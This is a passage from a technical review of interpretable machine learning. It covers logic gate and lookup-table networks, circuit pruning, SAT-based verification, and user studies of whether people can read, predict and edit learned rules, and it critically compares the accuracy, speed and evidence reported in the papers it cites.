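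Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues (2024), in *ReducedLUT*, measured the effect of such changes in networks that use much larger tables to classify handwritten digits and particle jets. They changed only entries that no training example had used. Filling these with random values lowered test accuracy on digits from 95.76% to 95.42%, or about 34 more errors in 10,000 images. On two jet networks, accuracy fell by 0.03 and 0.16 percentage points. When they chose the values to make the tables easier to compress, accuracy never fell by more than 0.01 points.

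Quine-McCluskey minimisation also picks values that shorten the description, so it may reduce accuracy by a similarly small amount. But individual predictions can change without changing accuracy, if as many become correct as become wrong. As with the bank's hardened rules, the mismatch between the shortened formulas and the nodes won't mislead anyone if the formulas replace the nodes.

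## Logic gate networks: rules that run as circuits

A truth table with two inputs describes a logic gate, the basic component of digital chips. TT-Sparse turns its truth tables into formulas for people to read, but a network made only of very small tables can also run directly as a circuit. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) trains such networks by gradient descent. The goal is speed after training, so these networks are a good test of the claim that learned logic is simpler to run.

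### One soft gate

Every input is 0 or 1, and each gate in the network takes two signals from the layer before it. Petersen and colleagues pick these connections at random before training and never change them. Two inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (true when exactly one input is true) and trivial gates that copy one input or always output 0. Training only selects which of the 16 gates to use at each position.

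During training, signals can take any value between 0 and 1. A soft gate treats its inputs a and b as the probabilities of two independent events and computes the probability that the hard gate would output 1. Each position stores 16 scores, a softmax turns them into probabilities pᵢ, and the output is the average of all 16 soft gates gᵢ:

$$f(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i\,g_i(a,b)$$

Suppose the inputs are 0.9 and 0.2, and 13 of the gates already have a probability close to 0.

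| Gate | Formula | Output | Probability | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 0.18 | 60% | 53% |
| OR | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 30% | 36% |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 | 10% | 11% |

The position outputs 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.46. If a higher output would reduce the loss, gradient descent raises the score of every gate whose own output is above 0.46 and lowers the rest. With a loss slope of −1 and a step size of 1, the probabilities change to those in the last column, and the output rises to 0.51.

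Hardening keeps only the most probable gate, which would be AND if training stopped here. For inputs of exactly 1 and 0, the soft position outputs 0.47, but the AND gate outputs 0. The two outputs agree only once a single gate has nearly all the probability.

Each class has its own group of gates in the last layer, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s. The larger network for handwritten digits has six layers of 64,000 gates, so each digit has 6,400 gates in the last layer.

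### Slow training, fast prediction

The 2022 experiments timed predictions on one thread of a 2.5 GHz processor. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Time per input | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary network | 98.40% | 2,200 µs | 0.4 h |
| MNIST | 384,000 gates | 98.47% | 7 µs | 5.3 h |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary network | 50.79% | 1,200 µs | 0.8 h |
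| CIFAR-10 | 512,000 gates | 57.39% | 7.3 µs | 7.4 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million gates | 62.14% | 73 µs (estimate) | 90.3 h |
| Adult | decision tree | 79.5% | 0.086 µs | |
| Adult | logistic regression | 84.8% | 0.063 µs | |
| Adult | 1,280 gates | 84.8% | 0.005 µs | |

Training takes much longer than for an ordinary network because every position computes all 16 soft gates with ordinary multiplications. After training, each position needs only one gate, stored in 4 bits. The 20 lines of code for a Deep Neural Decision Tree, or quick training on a GPU, save effort for whoever builds the model, while an efficient circuit saves time and energy on every prediction. If an hour of training counts the same as an hour of prediction, the MNIST circuit makes up for its extra 4.9 hours of training after about 8 million images.

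The speed advantage of about 300 times on MNIST is relative to an ordinary network with 22.6 million parameters, far more than the task needs. A smaller ordinary network with 118,282 parameters reached 97.92% accuracy in 14 µs, while a circuit with 48,000 gates reached 97.69% in 0.6 µs, about 22 times faster.

The software is also fast because one processor instruction can evaluate a gate for 64 inputs at once. If the Adult timings used batches of 64, a batch took about 0.33 µs, and a single applicant would take just as long, which is slower than the decision tree.

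### Filters made of gates

Random connections work poorly for photographs, because most gates compare two unrelated pixels. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, therefore build filters, small pattern detectors that look at one patch of the image at a time. Each filter is a tree of gates. A tree of depth 2 combines four inputs with three gates:

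$$f_3\big(f_1(a_1,a_2),\,f_2(a_3,a_4)\big)$$

In the main models, each filter has depth 3, with seven gates and eight inputs from a three-by-three patch of positions. The network applies the same gates at every position, then joins the results from four neighbouring positions with OR, so the output is 1 if the filter's pattern occurs at any of them. Unlike a decision tree, a filter has no branches to choose between, so it always evaluates all of its gates.

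Deep networks of soft gates are hard to train from random scores. The 16 gates form eight opposite pairs, such as AND and NAND, whose outputs add up to 1, so if all 16 are equally likely, a position outputs 0.5 regardless of its inputs. Petersen and colleagues instead initially give a probability of about 90% to the gate that copies a position's first input, which lets signals and gradients pass through many layers. Without this change, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.99% to 76.18%.

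Their largest network reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. XNOR-Net, a network with two-valued weights, needs 1.78 billion gates to reach 86.28%. But WideResNet, the ordinary network used for the Neural-Backed Decision Tree, reached 97.62%, so the circuit makes nearly six times as many errors.

The speed measurements come from smaller versions running on FPGAs, chips whose logic users can reconfigure. The FINN system runs networks with two-valued weights on FPGAs too.

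| Task | Model | Accuracy | Time per image | FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FINN | 98.40% | 641 ns | XC7Z045 |
| MNIST | 147,000 gates | 98.46% | 4 ns | XC7Z045 |
| MNIST | 566,000 gates | 99.23% | 5 ns | XC7Z045 |
| CIFAR-10 | FINN | 80.10% | 45,600 ns | XC7Z045 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 million gates | 80.17% | 24 ns | VU13P |

On CIFAR-10, the circuit is 1,900 times faster than FINN, but it ran on a much larger chip. On MNIST, where both systems used the same chip, the circuit is 160 times faster.

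### Lookup tables with six inputs

In *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks*, Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues (2024) replace the gates with lookup tables that take up to six inputs. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) notes that tables with two inputs give exactly the logic gate networks of 2022. Many FPGAs are built from six-input tables, so larger tables fit them better than two-input ones.

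Six inputs have 64 combinations, which allow 2⁶⁴, or 18.4 quintillion, different tables. That is too many to choose among as the soft gate does, so Bacellar and colleagues train the 64 entries directly. To estimate the slope for an input, they compare entries where that input is 1 with entries where it is 0, giving less weight to combinations further from the current one. Training also chooses the connections. Unlike a TT-Sparse node, such a table can represent any function of its inputs.

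They ran their MNIST models on the same type of FPGA as FINN:

| Model | Accuracy | Delay | Energy per image | Chip tables used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINN | 98.40% | 2,440 ns | 5,445 nJ | 83,000 |
| Two-input tables | 98.27% | 135 ns | 42.3 nJ | 10,300 |
| Six-input tables, large | 98.31% | 125 ns | 19.0 nJ | 4,600 |
| Six-input tables, small | 97.80% | 60 ns | 2.5 nJ | 2,100 |

These delays include the time to load the image through an interface that carries at most 112 bits per cycle at 200 MHz. At that rate, even 784 black-and-white pixels take 35 ns to load, so the 4 ns in the convolutional results must leave out this step or rely on a faster connection. FINN's two figures are the time between finished images, 641 ns, and the time each image spends in the system, 2,440 ns.

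The lookup tables do not use convolution, and they reached only 57.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also lose much of their speed advantage on an ordinary processor. Bacellar and colleagues compared them with XGBoost, a tree ensemble, on a $1.52 microcontroller. The most accurate version that fit in memory scored 97.9% on MNIST, against 90.2% for XGBoost, but it handled 16.5 images per second, against 81. Across seven datasets, it was 8.3 times slower than XGBoost on average. A version that used more memory per table was 15% faster than XGBoost and 1.2 points more accurate.

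### Accuracy lost at hardening

Petersen and colleagues reported in 2022 that hardening lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points on MNIST. The loss can be larger in deep networks on harder tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) reported a loss of up to 3%, which grew with depth on CIFAR-10. In a 12-layer network, 49.81% of the positions still had gate probabilities about as spread out as at the random start, so hardening picks their gates almost arbitrarily.

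Yousefi and colleagues address this by choosing each gate with the straight-through Gumbel softmax, the noisy selection method that worked badly in GradTree. It reduced the loss at hardening by 98% and reached the original method's best accuracy 4.5 times sooner. The noise may do less harm here because random changes to thousands of voting gates partly cancel out. Accuracy was still only about 57%, because they used the network without convolution.

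*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports that, in networks that also learn their connections, removing the two constant gates from the 16 options reduced the loss at hardening and prevented a drop in accuracy in networks with more than four layers. A constant gate discards both of its inputs, and the damage adds up with depth. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) hardens gates gradually during training, using the predicted effect on the final task to decide when each gate can safely be hardened.

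### Removing redundant gates

Many gates in a trained circuit are unnecessary. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) gives a simple procedure for removing them, which works backwards from the outputs and keeps only gates that can affect a result. It also replaces copying gates with wires and builds each negation into the next gate. Unlike the shortening of formulas in TT-Sparse, this procedure never changes a prediction.

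Software written by Petersen and colleagues reduced their largest MNIST network from 3,216,128 gates to 697,758. Their results list 1.27 million gates for the same model. The difference matches the size of the circuitry that counts votes, at about seven gates for each of 81,920 outputs, so vote counting takes up nearly half of the final circuit. Bacellar and colleagues avoid vote counting in their smallest models by training additional tables to turn the outputs into a class.

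Pruning doesn't necessarily beat training a small circuit from the start. In *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (2025), merging similar gates reduced a 9,000-gate network to about 4,500 gates, but the result was only as accurate as a 4,500-gate network trained from scratch. When training had chosen only the first layer's connections, a search found almost no logically equivalent gates. Learning connections in deeper layers created duplicates, and removing them brought the network back to about the same size.

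Gate counts also don't include wiring. Bacellar and colleagues couldn't fit several two-input networks onto their FPGA because the irregular connections needed too many wires. Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, had the same problem with six layers of 64,000 gates when designing a custom chip, so they used 18 layers of 4,000.

Fieldhouse and Tang also add the average chip area per gate to the training loss. An XOR gate takes 15.2 square micrometres in their process and a NAND gate 7.6, so training favours the smaller gate when both work. On MNIST, this reduced the area by 35% and accuracy from 98.04% to 97.66%. Nobody had manufactured the final design, but in simulation it classified 41.8 million images per second with about 97% accuracy and drew 83.88 milliwatts, or 2.0 nJ per image. Their comparison table lists 0.35 nJ, which doesn't match those figures.

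### Reading the circuit

Every step in these circuits is explicit logic, and the hardened circuit makes every prediction itself. However, a circuit with 61 million gates far exceeds the 50 conditions that TT-Sparse uses as its limit for human readability.

Repeated filters reduce the number of gates to read, but still leave far too many for a person to follow. The CIFAR-10 network with 16 million gates has 27,136 different filters, which contain about 190,000 gates in total. Its last layers add more than a million gates that it doesn't reuse. A reader also can't follow a single path, as they could in a decision tree, because every vote contributes to the result. In the six-layer MNIST network, each of the 64,000 votes can depend on up to 64 pixels.

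The gates between the inputs and the votes also have no names. A reader can work out that one computes "pixel 212 XOR pixel 590", but not what that means for a handwritten 7. Petersen and colleagues found that XOR and its opposite were the most common gates in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Turning on one input of an XOR gate can raise or lower the output depending on the other input, so the inputs to such a circuit have no simple ranking.

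Small circuits on tabular data are more promising. Bacellar and colleagues trained one on Australian credit applications. It was the size of seven NAND gates and 88.5% accurate, compared with 87.0% for XGBoost, a difference of about two applicants in a test set of 138. An OR counts as three NANDs, so the circuit has only a handful of gates, though its size doesn't include the comparisons that turn amounts into yes-or-no inputs. The rule would probably fit on one line, but Bacellar and colleagues were measuring chip area and did not print it.

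### Checking a circuit by machine

A computer can check logic that is too long for a person to read. A program called a SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that there are none. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to check whether changing a person's gender or ethnicity could change a circuit's prediction.

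A single formula contains two copies of the circuit. The copies receive two people who differ in the sensitive attribute but match on everything else, and the formula requires the two predictions to differ. It also requires the first prediction's confidence, which is the winning class's share of the votes, to exceed a chosen threshold. With 90 votes against 30, for example, the confidence is 75%. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, no such pair exists among all possible people, including those missing from the test data.

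Kresse and colleagues tested circuits with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each on five tabular datasets and searched for the lowest threshold that the solver could prove safe. For one of the largest circuits, trained on data about reoffending, every query took less than 10 seconds. On German Credit, most circuits with more than 100 gates per layer exceeded the eight-hour limit. The largest circuits had 900 gates, so the study provides little evidence about circuits with millions.

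The guarantee covers only predictions above the threshold. On the Adult income data, Kresse and colleagues also checked whether small changes to numerical features could change a prediction. When they allowed each feature to move by four or five steps, the safe threshold was so high that no possible input reached it, so the guarantee covered no predictions. The fairness check compares people who match on everything except gender, so a circuit could pass while using occupation as a substitute for gender.

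A solver also checks only the properties that someone specifies. A doctor reading the TT-Sparse heart model can notice that low cholesterol raises the predicted risk, but a solver would find this only if someone already suspected it. However, the solver covers every possible input, while a person reading even a seven-test tree can miss some, as the lava exception in the SYMPOL tree shows.

Networks that don't learn rules can also be checked by machine. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) translated networks with two-valued weights exactly into formulas for a SAT solver. Kresse and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier timings, so they didn't compare their networks directly with ordinary ones, and it remains unclear how much easier learned gates are to verify.

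## Tests with people: can readers follow and correct the rules?

Researchers have to test people to find out whether people can check learned rules. Someone who reads the loan tree might predict that it denies a 22-year-old, notice that the age threshold is wrong, correct the threshold, or decide whether to trust the tree. People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. A nurse could apply the TT-Sparse rule about low cholesterol correctly to every patient without noticing that it contradicts medical knowledge. Unlike better performance on the other three tasks, more trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it.

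### How length and new concepts affect readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people rule sets about the meals and medicines of invented aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble learned ones. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants had to choose a recommendation that fitted the rules (simulation), say whether a given recommendation fitted them (verification), or say whether changing one observation would change that answer (counterfactual).

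The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long. They varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each recommendation (2 or 5) and how often conditions recurred. They also varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that several rules use, such as "rainy and grumpy". Each concept either had a name, defined once, or appeared in full each time. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

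| Change to the rules | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term per recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Going from two lines to ten adds 8 or 9 seconds to a reader's time, while going from one concept to five adds about 24. Repetition had no significant effect. Length had a significant effect in only one of the two settings, but Lage and colleagues name recipes in the text and the clinical setting in the table. Four other comparisons are also reversed between the text and the table, so someone probably swapped the labels.

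Readers were slower when rules used named concepts than when the rules spelled everything out, although Lage and colleagues had expected the concepts to help. This matters for RRL because its complexity measure favours models that reuse nodes, and those nodes don't even have meaningful names.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly slowed them down. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy fell sharply. The study also excluded almost 60% of its recruits, so the results describe people who could already use such rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports related experiments with 600 recruits, in which accuracy did fall slightly as explanations got longer.

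The type of question made a larger difference. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were 0.24 and 0.18 times the odds for a simulation question. At those ratios, people who got 95% of the simulation questions right would get about 80% of the counterfactual ones right. A rejected loan applicant is likely to ask a counterfactual question, such as whether paying off the existing loan would have changed the decision.

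### The limit of 50 conditions

According to *TT-Sparse*, studies suggest that people cannot understand rule sets with a complexity above 50. It cites *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, a 2019 conference paper. The same seven researchers also wrote the report on the alien experiments, but that report contains no such limit.

The largest rule sets tested had ten lines with five terms in each recommendation, or 50 terms before counting the conditions. Accuracy didn't fall significantly. The statistical analysis also assumed that each extra line adds the same amount of time, so it couldn't have detected a point at which reading suddenly becomes impossible. Unless the conference paper has a result that the report leaves out, the limit of 50 is a convention rather than a measurement.

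A limit from these experiments wouldn't apply to TT-Sparse, because the participants could scan for the relevant line and ignore the rest. A reader of a TT-Sparse model has to evaluate every rule and add up the weights of those that hold, so 50 conditions may already be too many.

### Turning a user's tree into a network and back

In the alien experiments, people could only read the rules. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a program that also lets users change the rules. A user draws a decision tree, the program turns it into a neural network, and training improves the network. The program then turns the network back into a tree, which the user can accept, reject or edit again.

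The conversion from tree to network resembles the one by Biau and colleagues. Each test gets two units, one for "yes" and one for "no". The next layers combine the tests on a path with a soft AND, and the output layer combines the paths that lead to the same class with a soft OR:

$$p \text{ AND } q = \max(0,\; p+q-1) \qquad p_1 \text{ OR } p_2 = \min(1,\; p_1+p_2)$$

With hard tests, every value is 0 or 1 and the network reproduces the tree exactly. For training, however, Chen and colleagues replace the hard tests with sigmoids, and whether the network still matches the tree then depends on the units of the inputs. In the loan example, suppose an applicant without a loan is 30 and has a balance of $12,000. If the inputs are in dollars and years, the two tests give 1.00 and 0.97, so "approve" scores 0.97 and "deny" 0.03. If they are in tens of thousands of dollars and decades, the tests give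 only 0.54 and 0.59. "Approve" then scores 0.13 and "deny" 0.46, so the network denies an applicant whom the tree approves.

CoExplain offers two kinds of training. The cautious kind adjusts only the thresholds, and users can lock any threshold they want to keep. The other adjusts all the weights, including those of spare units that start at zero, so the tree can gain tests or change their order. CoExplain then approximates the network with a tree by fitting a CART tree to its predictions. Average fidelity was 97.5% on income data, 96.8% on house prices and 96.5% on heart disease. Since the network still makes the predictions, the displayed rules disagree with the actual prediction in about one case in 30.

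The loss includes two penalties to stop training from changing the user's rules beyond recognition, and the user sets their strength with sliders. One compares the new tree's predictions with those of the user's tree. The other is based on the tree edit distance, which is the number of node insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. This count has no gradient, so a second model learns to estimate it from the network's weights. As printed, the penalty measures only the error in this estimate. Minimising it would make the estimate accurate without bringing the trees closer together, so the working program presumably also lowers the estimated distance.

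### What 43 students could predict and change

Chen and colleagues first watched 14 students build their own decision trees. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over a more accurate tree that the researchers supplied. The students often didn't know where to set a threshold, and one asked what a normal resting blood pressure was. Someone who doesn't know this can follow a rule that tests blood pressure but can't tell whether its threshold is sensible.

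The main study had 43 students and three tasks: predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers divided each dataset into two parts with different patterns. They trained the original network on one part and gave every participant a "guideline" tree learned from the other, so the participants' knowledge conflicted with the network. Fifteen people could only read the network's tree, 14 edited rules by hand, and 14 edited with CoExplain's suggestions. Participants predicted the model's output for 20 cases per task, first without seeing the rules and then while seeing them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

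| Task | Reading only | Editing by hand | Editing with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, rules hidden | 66.6 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Income, rules shown | 77.1 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| House prices, rules hidden | 61.6 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| House prices, rules shown | 61.9 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Heart disease, rules hidden | 60.5 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Heart disease, rules shown | 74.4 | 92.8 | 93.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that people understand a model better if they help write its rules. That may be true, but the groups were predicting the outputs of different models. The readers' network contradicted what they had just learned, while the editors' network followed their own rules. A fairer test would show each editor's finished tree to someone who hadn't worked on it.

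The readers' trees had at most four levels, and anyone who followed the displayed branches should have matched the network about 97% of the time. On house prices, readers matched it only 62% of the time, and seeing the rules barely helped. One reader objected that more bedrooms led to a low price when they should logically lead to a high one. Some readers may have answered with what they thought was right instead of following the tree. So even a small tree doesn't guarantee that people can predict the model, at least when its rules conflict with their expectations.

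The study also measured how well the models fitted the two parts of the data:

| | Reading only | Editing by hand | Editing with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edit distance from the guideline tree | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Edits per task | | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Editing time per task, in minutes | | 7.2 | 3.4 |

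People can therefore bring a model closer to what they know within minutes, though it then performs worse on the original data. CoExplain reduced that loss and halved the editing time. The study is weaker evidence on whether people can find mistakes, because the editors started from the guideline tree and didn't have to discover errors in an unfamiliar one.

The editors also accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits and did not always check them. One pharmacy student accepted a threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar, which is when an outside check would be most useful.

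### Finding wrong predictions and trusting the explanation

Wan and colleagues argued in their 2020 article that people can verify or challenge each intermediate decision in a tree separately. The Neural-Backed Decision Trees paper tested the idea with surveys. In one, respondents saw explanations for three pictures and had to pick out the one the model had misclassified, without seeing the final prediction. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses when they saw the tree's path, such as "animal, then mammal", with a probability for each step. They succeeded in 87 when they saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network.

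The paper calls this a threefold improvement, but random guessing would succeed about 200 times. The tree's path therefore helped only a little, and the saliency maps did much worse than guessing. One reason the path didn't help more is that the survey hid the last decision, where about 37% of the tree's errors happen.

Another survey used pictures so blurred that people identified only 27% of them unaided. Respondents then saw two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its path and one from an ordinary network with a saliency map. They followed the tree in 52% of responses and the network in 28%, although each was right for 30% of the pictures. A third survey asked which explanation people trusted more when both models predicted the same class. Of the 374 respondents who chose one, 65.9% chose the tree's. For misclassified pictures, the share was 73.5%. The paper counts these results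 as evidence of greater trust, but people trusted the tree more whether or not it was right. A clinical study by Bussone and colleagues (2015), which Lage and colleagues summarise, similarly found that very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much.

There is less evidence from readers that hard single-feature trees are easier to interpret than soft trees. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the SYMPOL paper, argues that soft trees are hard to interpret because each test combines several features. The comparison in Marton's thesis relies on the author's own judgement of printed trees. The closest evidence from readers is a 2005 paper on proteins by Hayete and Bienkowska, which according to Lage and colleagues found a preference for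 trees without oblique splits (tests that combine features). That preference doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes with such trees.

The studies with participants measured different outcomes:

| Study | Predicting the output | Finding an error | Correcting the model | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | yes | no | no | no, only ease of use |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | no | partly, with a guideline | no, only self-rated understanding |
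| Neural-Backed Decision Trees | no | yes, wrong predictions | no | yes |

None of them asked people to find and repair a fault in the rules. The SYMPOL tree that can send its agent into lava would be a good case to try. Researchers could give the seven-test tree to people who don't know about the fault, count how many find it, and check whether their repairs cause new failures.

### Measures that need no participants

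Tests with people are slow and expensive, so most papers count nodes, leaves or conditions instead. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that a reader doesn't visit every node to work out one action. They therefore use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working it out by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

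Researchers copied trained networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, oblique trees, weighted sums and small networks. To compare them fairly, they rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every calculation written out. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score regardless of their size, because software libraries hid the differences.

Judged by running time, trees were easier to read than networks, but judged by program size, a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The type of policy that best balanced reward and readability depended on the task. It was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for the video game Pong.

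Kohler and colleagues regard the measures as validated because they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. They did not compare the measures with how long actual readers took or how many errors they made, and there are reasons to expect differences. One of their printed policies, which drives a car up a hill, computes three weighted sums with six multiplications, such as 30.830 times the car's speed. A processor multiplies such numbers almost as quickly as it compares them, but a person doesn't. Program size can also be misleading, because replacing "s[0]" with "car_position" throughout makes a program longer but easier to read.

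The alien experiments show a similar weakness in counting conditions. A count treats all conditions alike, but a new concept added several times as much to readers' time as an extra line did. Repeating a condition also raises the count, yet it had no significant effect on speed. Lage and colleagues also mention two earlier papers that found larger models are sometimes easier to understand. Counts are still useful for comparing versions of one model, such as a tree before and after pruning, but not for deciding whether a 40-condition rule list is easier to read than a 60-node tree.

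### Do human studies show that trees are easier to read?

Ringer and Tokic write that human-subject studies have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies, but neither of the two works they cite is such a study. *Comprehensible classification models* (Freitas, 2014) is a position paper that discusses other people's experiments, and *The mythos of model interpretability* (Lipton, 2017) is an essay about what "interpretable" means. Kohler and colleagues also write that user studies have shown trees to be easier to understand than networks, citing Freitas's paper among other works. They cite Lipton for the opposite possibility, that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree.

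The experiments that Lage and colleagues summarise mostly compare one readable format with another, and the results vary. Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that people preferred trees to decision tables, which list every combination of conditions in a grid, for tasks involving games. For credit scoring, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people preferred tables and made fewer mistakes with them. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) found that people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists. This last result is consistent with the difficulty of reading the tenth rule in a NeuRules list.
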